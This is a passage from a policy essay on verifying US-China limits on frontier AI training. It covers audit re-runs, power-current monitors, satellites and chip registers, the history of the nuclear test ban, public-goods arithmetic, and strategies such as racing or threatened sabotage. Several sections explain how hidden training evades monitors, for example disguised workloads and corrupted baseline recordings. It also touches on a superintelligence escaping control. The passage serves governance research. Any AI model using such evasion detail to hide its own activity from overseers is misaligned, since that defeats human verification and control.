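American and Chinese developers would both have to hold back to allow an extra year or two for slow safety experiments, and neither would do that for long on trust. If the two governments agreed that nobody could start a training run above a set size until earlier models had passed certain tests, each would have to convince the other that its own companies were complying. They could prove it by opening every data centre and handing over the code, but neither side would accept that, because a rival could then copy the parameters of a model that had cost billions of dollars to develop.

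*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four claims. A developer has to show that it did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. A developer that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever claim the other side checks least well, so excellent checks on three of them help little if nobody can check the fourth.

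### Checking a secret without learning it

One way to protect secrets is to use a small group of computers that both sides guard. Say a Chinese developer has declared a training run. American inspectors bring their own chips to a sealed room and make sure nobody tampers with them. Chinese guards supervise the inspectors and control everything that leaves the room. The developer puts in its code and data, the chips repeat parts of the training run, and the only output is whether the results match.

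The inspectors don't need to repeat the whole run. If a share $f$ of the developer's record is false and the chips re-run $k$ segments chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 5% of the record is false, re-running 60 randomly chosen segments gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. This assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it, which researchers have not yet shown. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes a pilot of a re-running system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm has an interest in the field's success, and a pilot on one rack is far from a system that two hostile governments would rely on.

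### Eight ways to watch

No single method covers all four claims well, and the methods that are ready now tend to reveal the least about what a chip is doing.

| Method | What it can show | What the monitored side gives up | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | That a large data centre exists | Almost nothing | Available now |
| Chip records | Who owns which chips, and where | Ownership and location data | Available soon for new chips, harder for old ones |
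| Inspections and cameras | That declared chips are present and nobody has moved them | Access to buildings | Available once governments agree |
| Power sensors beside chips | Whether activity fits the declared work | A rough pattern of activity | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps and re-running | Whether a declared training run took place | Code and data, inside a guarded system | Designs and pilots |
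| Security features inside chips | What code a chip ran | Detailed records, protected by encryption | Needs years of work |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Hidden projects and false declarations | Access to staff | Available now, reliability unknown |
| National intelligence | Any of the four claims, with luck | No consent needed | Available now, hard to prove to others |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations needs 32,500 chips, so a single site holding them all would be visible. If the compute needed fell a hundredfold, the site would draw about a third of a megawatt and look like any other building. The public record has gaps even for large sites. The facilities in Epoch AI's catalogue hold 15% of the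 world's 20.2 million frontier chips, though Epoch AI looked only for large facilities. It could link 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to track chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and every sale could be recorded in a shared register. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also rely on this kind of tracking in their draft agreement to halt dangerous AI development. For chips already in use, inspectors would need help from the owners, who may not all be honest.

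Inspections have a good precedent in the INF Treaty of 1987, under which American inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at data centres could similarly count chips and watch the doors without seeing any code. They could also check the cabling. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. However, the slow connections could also block legitimate services, such as those that handle video.

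### Listening to a chip's power supply

A sensor on a chip's power cable can detect hidden training in laboratory conditions. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work, which meant answering users' requests or sitting idle, and used it to flag any five-second stretch that looked different. Although the model was fitted without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 complete episodes of one kind of hidden training, usually within about three seconds.

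Two earlier tests in 2026 used models that learnt from examples of training. The models identified ordinary training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but one fell to 43% when the training was disguised in a way it had not learnt. Kimpson's method avoids part of this problem because it needs only examples of permitted work. But it depends heavily on inspectors getting a complete and honest recording of that work. Kimpson found that with a poor recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has stopped working.

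His monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is excellent for one chip, but across 10,000 chips it would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once. Kimpson tested only one chip running a tiny model, and didn't test the monitor against an operator who adjusted to its results, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work against a government.

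Network taps give a fuller picture because they record the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a tap that both sides could trust. A tap can also be used to spy, so Baker and colleagues want both governments to approve one simple, public design and take random units apart to check them. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, which publishes both its failures and its successes.

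Security features inside the chip could be the most precise method. A chip could sign a record of the code it ran, and encryption could hide the code from the inspectors. But Baker and colleagues point out that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products, and manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years. Most of that time has passed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates the technology as needing research before governments can use it on AI chips.

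What people know is harder to hide than data, which can be encrypted. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, and a secret project of that size would need many people to keep quiet. Interviews and protected whistleblowing could begin quickly, and could also reveal attempts to tamper with sensors. These methods get weaker as AI does more of the work, because a violation would then need fewer people.

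### How likely does detection have to be?

Monitoring can deter cheating long before it is perfect. Suppose a government gains $G$ from a secret violation that succeeds and loses $L$ if the other side catches it. With a detection probability of $p$, cheating stops paying when

$$pL>(1-p)G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
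| 30 | 70 | More than 30% |
| 50 | 50 | More than 50% |
| 90 | 10 | More than 90% |

Penalties matter as much as monitoring. If the United States and China each expected the other to respond to a violation with only a protest, even very good monitoring would do little to deter violations.

Several modest methods can together do what none could do alone. Take the middle row, where the detection probability has to exceed 50%, and suppose that chip records would catch a violation 30% of the time, power sensors 25% and staff interviews 20%. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

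$$1-(0.70\times0.75\times0.80)=58\%$$

The independence matters a great deal because all three methods could fail together. If the chip records miss a building, inspectors will probably not install sensors there or interview its staff. Intelligence agencies might still find it, since they don't start from those records.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries racing for advanced AI. In its model, the only penalty for cheating is that the race resumes. With the values chosen for the model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. But a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection 68% of the time, and a defence minister would probably want much better odds.

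The model also suggests that achieving those odds could be expensive. Its figures imply that inspectors have about a year to find a violation, and that at the 32% level they would take 31 months on average. To cut a cheat's chance of success to 10%, they would have to work about six times as fast, finding violations in about five months on average. Each country accepts monitoring only if it costs less than the country gains from the agreement. These numbers come from assumed payoffs, not measurements, but the trade-off between faster detection and cost would exist with other payoffs too.

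Monitoring can also reduce the gain from cheating. Without it, a country that breaks its promise may get a long head start before its rival notices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes an agreement more stable because such a lead is harder to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that two rational governments might trust each other even with fairly weak checks, if both believe that a race would end in disaster. That shared belief is doubtful, given how differently American and Chinese officials describe the danger.

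False alarms are the other half of the problem. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a country is cheating, and that the monitoring catches a violation 58% of the time but accuses an honest country 5% of the time. When the alarm goes off, the probability of a real violation is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.58}{0.10\times0.58+0.90\times0.05}\approx56\%$$

A president could hardly cancel a treaty on those odds. Someone has to inspect the site in person, and Washington and Moscow disagreed for years over the right to carry out such inspections for nuclear tests.

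### The earthquake problem

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Scoville recalls in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that four Soviet-bloc delegations took part, but that it was in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. They studied air samples, sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals, and agreed on a network of 170 control posts, according to the National Security Archive.

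Underground explosions were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Seismic stations could detect many small tremors without showing which were bombs, so Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They also wanted international staff at the control posts. The newspaper report *DEADLOCK AT GENEVA* noted that by February 1959 the Soviet delegate was objecting to such staff even at posts in India, Sweden and Mexico.

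The two sides then argued over the number of inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted 20, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer and said the West only wanted to send spies. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

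Research helped to narrow this gap. In 1959 the United States began Project Vela, a large programme to improve the detection of nuclear tests, and Time reported that more reassuring scientific studies had led Washington to consider a smaller inspection system. But the difference between seven visits and three was tiny compared with the size of the Soviet Union, and research could not settle how many foreign inspectors either government should tolerate.

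In August 1963 they gave up trying to agree on the number and signed a narrower treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor largely from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next 30 years. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963, but a treaty banning all tests was almost three decades away.

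In July 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, made the next advance in access when it installed seismic stations with the Soviet Academy of Sciences near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Moscow let American scientists operate the instruments alongside Soviet colleagues, close to one of its most secret places, though the instruments themselves weren't revolutionary. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in a Joint Verification Experiment, and in 1990 they ratified limits on underground tests that they had signed in the 1970s.

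The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. Its worldwide monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin because the treaty is still not in force. 44 named countries have to ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

AI training is harder to monitor from abroad than underground explosions, which send waves across borders whether or not the government responsible cooperates. A training run emits nothing that a foreign instrument could identify from a thousand kilometres away, so an AI agreement would depend much more on access to buildings and equipment. On the other hand, inspectors could track AI chips from the few factories that make them, while those monitoring underground tests have to deal with earthquakes in many places.

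### Is political will the real shortage?

Sceptics can point out that governments already have methods they don't use. Inspectors could start counting chips next year, and Scher and Thiergart think physical access could often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered such access. Even the incident channel, which needs no new science, was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Kevin Rudd had understood that it was. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. A government that believes this has little reason to accept a shared limit, however well it could check the other side's compliance.

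Leaders do sign agreements they cannot check, but mostly ones that require little of them, and a limit on frontier training would require a great deal. Biden and Xi's promise on nuclear weapons had no verification, but it required little of either side. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and it seemed to require little of the United States, which had already given up its own. Rivals can also break such agreements at little risk. After signing the ban, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons.

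Research can also reduce the political will an agreement requires. If inspectors can't tell permitted work from prohibited training, the safest rule is to switch the chips off, which would hurt the hospitals and companies that use them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that better checks let permitted work continue, which makes an agreement less disruptive and therefore easier to support. A security ministry can also accept a sensor that reveals only a pattern of electric current more easily than a foreign engineer with a copy of the code.

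Political will currently seems scarcer than technology, at least for the simplest measures, but it can appear suddenly. Washington and Moscow signed the 1963 treaty less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and it covered the tests they could monitor without inspectors. If an AI accident frightened both governments as badly, they would probably want an agreement within months, but Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research first.

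Some of that research would be more useful if Americans and Chinese did it together, because neither government would trust a device that the other had built alone. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend thinking jointly about how to develop methods that both sides trust. Their team, which includes Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Wang Dong of Peking University, accepts that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Scientists could do much of this work before their governments agree on any limit, as the seismologists did in Kazakhstan, but they would still need permission to bring the equipment in.

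## Why might any single lever fail on its own?

Anyone who wants to steer AI depends on others, much as the seismologists in Kazakhstan had good instruments but needed Moscow's permission to install them. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could get Fable 5 taken offline, but his department couldn't build the classifier that let the model return. Anthropic could, but it can't make Moonshot use one.

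No single lever is enough if a good outcome requires several conditions and no single actor can bring about all of them. For AI, plausibly, researchers must find a safety method that works, the leading developers must use it, governments must compel reluctant developers to use it, and Washington and Beijing must reach an arrangement that keeps each from dropping its rules for fear of the other.

If both premises are true, no actor can secure a good outcome alone. One actor can still reduce the danger, as Anthropic does when it blocks questions about chemical weapons whatever its competitors do. The premises also don't imply that the actors will work together. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) infers directly from the claim that no country can address global challenges alone that cooperation is "the most rational choice". But a country that can't solve a problem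 alone may still do best by leaving the work to others.

### What each actor lacks

The five tests show what each kind of actor needs from the others.

| Test | National leaders | Administrations | Companies | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Their own government, and a rival's through a deal | Every company under their law, and foreign buyers of controlled chips | Their own models; for platforms, also their customers | Any developer that chooses to use the result |
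| Speed | Days to weeks | Hours with an existing power, years for a new law | Hours | Usually years |
| Durability | Low, since a successor can drop a deal | Low for orders, higher for statutes | Low for promises, permanent for published models | High, since people keep what they have learnt |
| Knowledge | Depends on advisers | Depends heavily on companies | Best on their own models, poor on foreign governments | Deep but narrow |
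| Independence | Need agencies and support at home | Need facts from companies and help from foreign suppliers | Need chips, cloud computing and a government that lets them work | Needs funding, compute and a developer to use the result |

One actor often has what another lacks. Administrations can bind companies but learn many of the facts about AI models from them, and companies can't bind their competitors. A research result can outlast the president who funded it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes too far when it cites Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order and concludes that such reversals make long-term cooperation nearly impossible. The INF Treaty survived five presidents before Trump withdrew from it, though few arrangements on AI have a treaty's protection.

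Actors can often block each other more easily than they can do each other's jobs. Trump can't run export controls without the Commerce Department, which reportedly delayed his decision for half a year by doing nothing. A developer can also keep a new safety method out of its own models by ignoring it.

Actors with complementary strengths may still want different things. OpenAI has the technical staff that a regulator lacks, but its president helped pay for the campaign against Bores.

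### The best contributor and the weakest

It is easier to see why one strong actor may not be enough by asking how individual efforts add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied this for public goods, which people can use whether or not they paid for them, and which one person's use doesn't reduce for others. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer examined two other rules. If $x_i$ is what actor $i$ contributes, the amount everybody gets is

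$$X_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i x_i,\qquad X_{\text{weakest link}}=\min_i x_i,\qquad X_{\text{best shot}}=\max_i x_i$$

Suppose five developers have safeguards against weapons requests that rate 9, 8, 8, 7 and 2 out of 10. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the developer rated 2, so the public's protection is only 2. It stays at 2 even if the best developer improves from 9 to 10. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the same point about companies whose security is much better than their competitors'. But only one developer needs to discover how to build a safeguard that rates 9. If it publishes the method, the other four can use it.

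Scott Barrett applied the distinction to countries in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Discovering a polio vaccine was a best-shot problem. A private American foundation funded the research behind two vaccines that people around the world use. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the disease can return as long as it survives in one country. Finding a safety method for AI is like finding the vaccine, and getting every developer to use it is like eradicating the disease.

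Eradicating a disease can nearly fail even when it is an excellent investment. Eradicating smallpox cost an additional $100 million or so over roughly ten years and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits were 459 times the cost. But some poor countries couldn't afford to eliminate the disease. Rich countries had good reason to help because they would save an estimated $350 million a year once they could stop vaccinating their own people. Similarly, a developer with a good filter could give it to competitors that can't afford to build one, though this wouldn't help with a competitor that doesn't want a filter.

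Hirshleifer found that weakest-link goods, where the total depends on the smallest contribution, are easier to supply than best-shot goods, where it depends on the largest. With a weakest-link good, an actor that contributes less than the others lowers the total for itself too. With a best-shot good, everybody can wait for somebody else to make the effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with experiments in which people contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported it.

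Whether this good news applies to AI depends on what a developer gains by leaving out a safeguard. Barrett asks whether the last country with a disease would benefit from eliminating it once all the others had done so. If it would, the countries only have to coordinate. If it wouldn't, they face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by holding back whatever the others do, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. Developers probably face a prisoners' dilemma when a safeguard is costly, because the last one without it can win customers from the others, as in the race model. If the safeguard is cheap, the last developer may benefit from adding it, as the last country with smallpox would from eliminating the disease.

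A safety method may never be developed if no single company would gain enough to pay for it. Suppose a method would cost $1 billion to develop and would be worth $600 million to each of three developers. Together they would gain $1.8 billion, but none of them would pay for it alone. If one developer were large enough to gain $1.2 billion, it would probably pay, and the others would benefit for free. A company may well fund a filter that lets it sell its model sooner. Companies are less likely to fund verification equipment, because most of its value depends on an agreement that governments haven't made.

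In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether the idea of a public good fits AI safety. The idea fits some parts of AI safety better than others. For example, anyone can use a published training method, but a filter on Anthropic's servers mainly prevents misuse of Anthropic's models.

Governments that can't rely on the weakest contributor may prepare for its failure instead. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. A government that doubts foreign AI safeguards has the same reason to spend on protecting its own hospitals and power grid.

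### What the arithmetic shows

Suppose that all four conditions have to hold, that they are independent of one another and that each has a 60% chance. The chance of a good outcome is then

$$0.6^4\approx13\%$$

If any one of them were enough, the chance would be

$$1-0.4^4\approx97\%$$

| Case | Chances of the four conditions | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All four have to hold | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 13% |
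| One becomes certain | 100%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 22% |
| All improve | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 41% |
| Any one is enough | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 97% |
| All have to hold and one is weak | 90%, 90%, 90%, 20% | 15% |
| The weak one gains ten points | 90%, 90%, 90%, 30% | 22% |
| A strong one gains ten points | 100%, 90%, 90%, 20% | 16% |

These numbers are invented, so 13% is not a forecast. But the chance of success depends heavily on whether all the conditions have to hold. If they do, failure in this example is 78% likely even with a perfect solution to the alignment problem.

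The weakest condition deserves attention because making it ten percentage points more likely raises the chance of success by 7.3 points, compared with 1.6 points for the same improvement in a strong condition. That makes the improvement 4.5 times as valuable, but it might also be more than 4.5 times as hard to achieve. If the weakest condition is an arrangement between Washington and Beijing, a mathematician who knows nobody in either government may still do more good by working on alignment.

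Even if no lever is enough on its own, people shouldn't necessarily divide their effort equally. Suppose three levers each have a 90% chance of success, a fourth has a 20% chance, and people can add forty percentage points in total. If they add ten to each, the chance that all four succeed rises to 30%. If they add all forty to the weakest, it rises to 44%. But if all four start at 60%, equal shares do slightly better, giving 24% instead of 22%.

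### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. He divided the campaign into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied the chances together. Trump won the nomination. The arithmetic was correct, but a candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should go up. Critics call this mistake the multiple stage fallacy.

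The exact rule for four conditions takes this into account:

$$P(A\cap B\cap C\cap D)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A\cap B)\,P(D\mid A\cap B\cap C)$$

The second term, for example, is the chance that developers use a safety method, given that researchers have found one that works. Someone who estimated general adoption at 60% might estimate this at 90%, especially if the method is cheap. People also tend to avoid giving very high probabilities, which makes a long list of stages look less likely than it is.

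A common cause can make a large difference. Say there is a 50% chance of an AI accident that frightens everybody. After such an accident each condition has a 90% chance, and without one each has a 30% chance. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold is now

$$\frac{0.9^4+0.3^4}{2}\approx33\%$$

Conditions can also substitute for one another. If developers might all adopt a safeguard voluntarily, or a law might compel them to, only one of the two has to happen. If each has an independent 60% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 84%, and the joint chance rises from 13% to 30%.

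People who list many ways to succeed can overestimate their chances. If ten plans each have a 20% chance of working and are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. But if all ten need advanced chips to stay scarce, they could easily fail together.

These corrections are serious objections to the 13% figure, but they weaken the claim that no lever is enough by less. The chance of meeting all four necessary conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one. If three conditions each have a 90% chance and the fourth has a 20% chance, the joint chance is at most 20%, even with perfect correlation. Raising that limit requires making the least likely condition more likely or showing that it isn't necessary.

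### Is AI harder to control than nuclear weapons?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan (2025) thinks the conditions for coordinating on AI are worse than they were for any weapon that countries have managed to limit. He describes a trap with five features: there are several independent actors; each can hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead harms the others; each gains more by pressing ahead, whatever the others do; everyone would still prefer that all of them held back; and nobody can enforce restraint.

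He concludes that each of the usual solutions leaves the trap in place. A company that slows down voluntarily falls behind. Governments can't verify that others are following a treaty, and developers can avoid national rules by moving to another country. Even successful safety research can't end the race, because a perfectly aligned system still gives an enormous advantage to whoever has it first. This last point matters most to the argument that no single lever is enough, since many people hope that solving alignment would be.

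Dasdan then compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and rates AI worst on all of them. His most convincing point is that AI has both civilian and military uses. A country that gave up chemical weapons lost very little in peacetime, but the same AI model can help a factory, a hospital and an army. A strict limit would therefore leave a country both poorer and militarily weaker.

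Dasdan's claim that AI development is fundamentally impossible to verify is much weaker, since satellites can find the data centres that today's largest training runs need. He lists biological weapons as observable, but the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme, and he cites research that blames poor verification for making the ban on these weapons largely ineffective. He also rates the barriers to entering the AI industry as low, even though he puts the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

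He also tries to measure the difficulty. He rates each of the five features as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. AI gets 3,981, while nuclear rivalry, climate change and bank runs each get 1,000. Dasdan describes this as a difference of orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of four. Rating one feature a step higher multiplies the index by $10^{1/5}\approx1.58$, so three such steps account for the whole difference:

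$$1.58^3\approx4$$

Those steps are his own judgements, and he calls the index a rough guide. The AI figure also applies to future systems at or above human level. In a footnote, he puts current AI competition at about 1,000, the same as nuclear rivalry, though his formula gives 1,585.

Bank runs show a problem with the theory of the trap, which requires pressing ahead to be the better choice whatever others do. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw. Depositors need reassurance, which deposit insurance provides. Some AI developers may be in the same position. If Anthropic really would pause once its competitors verifiably did, reliable information about whether they had paused could change what it does.

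Dasdan supports his theory with the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so this is weak evidence about rivals at peace. His tests for AI are more useful. He says a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers would prove him wrong, as would a global limit on compute that everyone obeyed. The pauses and delays of 2026 lasted weeks, which fits his prediction that voluntary pauses will fail or soon collapse. But if pressing ahead were always the better choice, OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't have stopped work on their own, even for weeks, unless they expected to gain from stopping.

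### When would one lever be enough?

By Dasdan's own reasoning, a single lever could be enough, because removing any one of the trap's five features would end it. For example, reliable verification would make restraint enforceable. He doubts that anyone can remove a feature completely, but a partial change may be enough for some problems.

The US administration might be enough on its own for a problem that can be fixed before other countries catch up. American companies build the most capable models, so the administration could set the terms for those models by imposing rules on a handful of firms. Software companies would then have as long as the American lead lasts, perhaps six months in cybersecurity, to find and repair serious flaws before everyone had a model that could exploit them. The same delay would be much less useful against a model that helps people make biological weapons, because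 nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in six months.

An agreement between two leaders might also sustain itself if only their two countries mattered. Barrett's example is the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes. If one starts polluting again, the other can credibly threaten to do the same, since cleaning up alone isn't worth the cost. When many countries are involved, the others might hurt themselves by punishing one cheat, so their threat is less believable. Having only two leading AI powers is an advantage in this respect. But each has to notice cheating before the other gains a decisive lead, so the agreement depends on verification research, as the test ban did. Leaders need less help when a promise requires little of anyone else, such as a promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

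Research could be enough if every developer gained more than it lost by using a safety method. Barrett notes that once enough countries adopt a technology, others may want it too, without any enforcement. In 1967 Sweden switched to driving on the right because of traffic with its neighbours, without a treaty forcing it to. A bank that uses AI agents from several companies might refuse any agent that lacked a common safeguard, and developers would then have to include it to keep the bank as a customer. This could work well against accidents, but it would do less against people who want to cause harm, because they could remove the safeguard from an open-weight model. It also wouldn't stop a company or government from using a well-aligned system to gain extreme power.

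One company could be enough on its own if it were so far ahead that only its models were dangerous, and if it used its lead to develop AI carefully. But the public would then depend on the judgement of whoever ran it. Dasdan sees a similar danger in merging all advanced AI development into one global project, which would end the race but could give its managers permanent control over the technology.

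## How do the main strategies combine the levers?

The strategies now under discussion all use several levers, and they differ mainly in who acts first and what the other actors then have to do.

| Strategy | Who acts first | What others then have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the American lead | US administration | Companies build fast, guard their models and solve alignment in time |
| Threaten to sabotage a rival's project | Leaders and intelligence services | Rivals believe the threat and hold back |
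| Halt progress towards superintelligence | American and Chinese leaders | Agencies find the chips, companies stop large training runs, researchers improve the checks |
| Organise other states | The EU and medium-sized powers | Companies comply to keep their customers there |
| Fit the plan to the political will | Whoever is willing | Depends on how many others join |

Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

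### Keeping the American lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported a similar warning in June. That same week, two Republicans in Congress, Brian Mast and Jim Banks, worried publicly that China was eroding the lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). Bessent rejects a pause because "China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

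Under this strategy, the administration restricts China's access to chips and avoids domestic rules that would slow American developers. Companies have to keep building, and towns have to accept the data centres. Bessent's September remarks seemed partly aimed at Americans fighting such projects near their homes.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI at least as good as the best humans in every intellectual field. People who want to race for it assume that it is possible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security therefore depends on who wins, and that rivals are racing too. Bessent may not hold all four beliefs. In May he said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the administration wanted the best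 balance of innovation and safety (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*).

Safety is also an argument for speed. Researchers may need powerful models to learn how to align them, so slowing AI down could slow safety research. The agents that Chen and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.8 are some evidence for this, because weaker models could hardly have done the same work.

Some of the pressure to race came from companies that stood to profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Their financial interest is a good reason to check their figures, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

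### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the AI race is worth as much as those racing think. A country with a small lead may not be able to dominate others, and a large lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal models. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level stops the best-resourced state attackers. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not come to dominate the world, and Soviet spies helped Moscow catch up.

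They also think racing makes AI more dangerous. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they do less safety work at every level of ability. A test that exposes a dangerous model is also of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Parliaments also don't pass laws faster to keep up with AI development.

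They express the choice as a game between two countries, with these payoffs to each:

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When holding back pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the rival is more than 33% likely to hold back |

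The last column follows from the other numbers. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, then in the last row holding back is the better choice when

$$5q>3q+(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\frac{1}{3}$$

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use only the order of the payoffs, so the 33% is an illustration. But the table shows how much their case depends on the last step. Even if racing is very dangerous and winning is worth less than people think, a country in the third row never does worse by racing. Holding back becomes attractive only if cooperation brings large benefits of its own, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

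Supporters of the lead-first strategy could argue that China will race whatever the United States does, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race. They take no position on what to do if one were. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's rhetoric or investment that it is racing to AGI. American efforts to dominate could provoke it to start. NDTV Profit reported that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but his remark is what one would expect if each side's racing helps cause the other's.

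### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time. According to an AI Safety Newsletter summary with the same title, they reason that a country that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control and endanger everybody. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project either way, and the threat of sabotage alone might stop the country from starting. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

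Leaders would have to make clear which projects they would not tolerate, and intelligence services would have to find those projects. Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and with building up national strength, so chip controls and domestic industry remain important.

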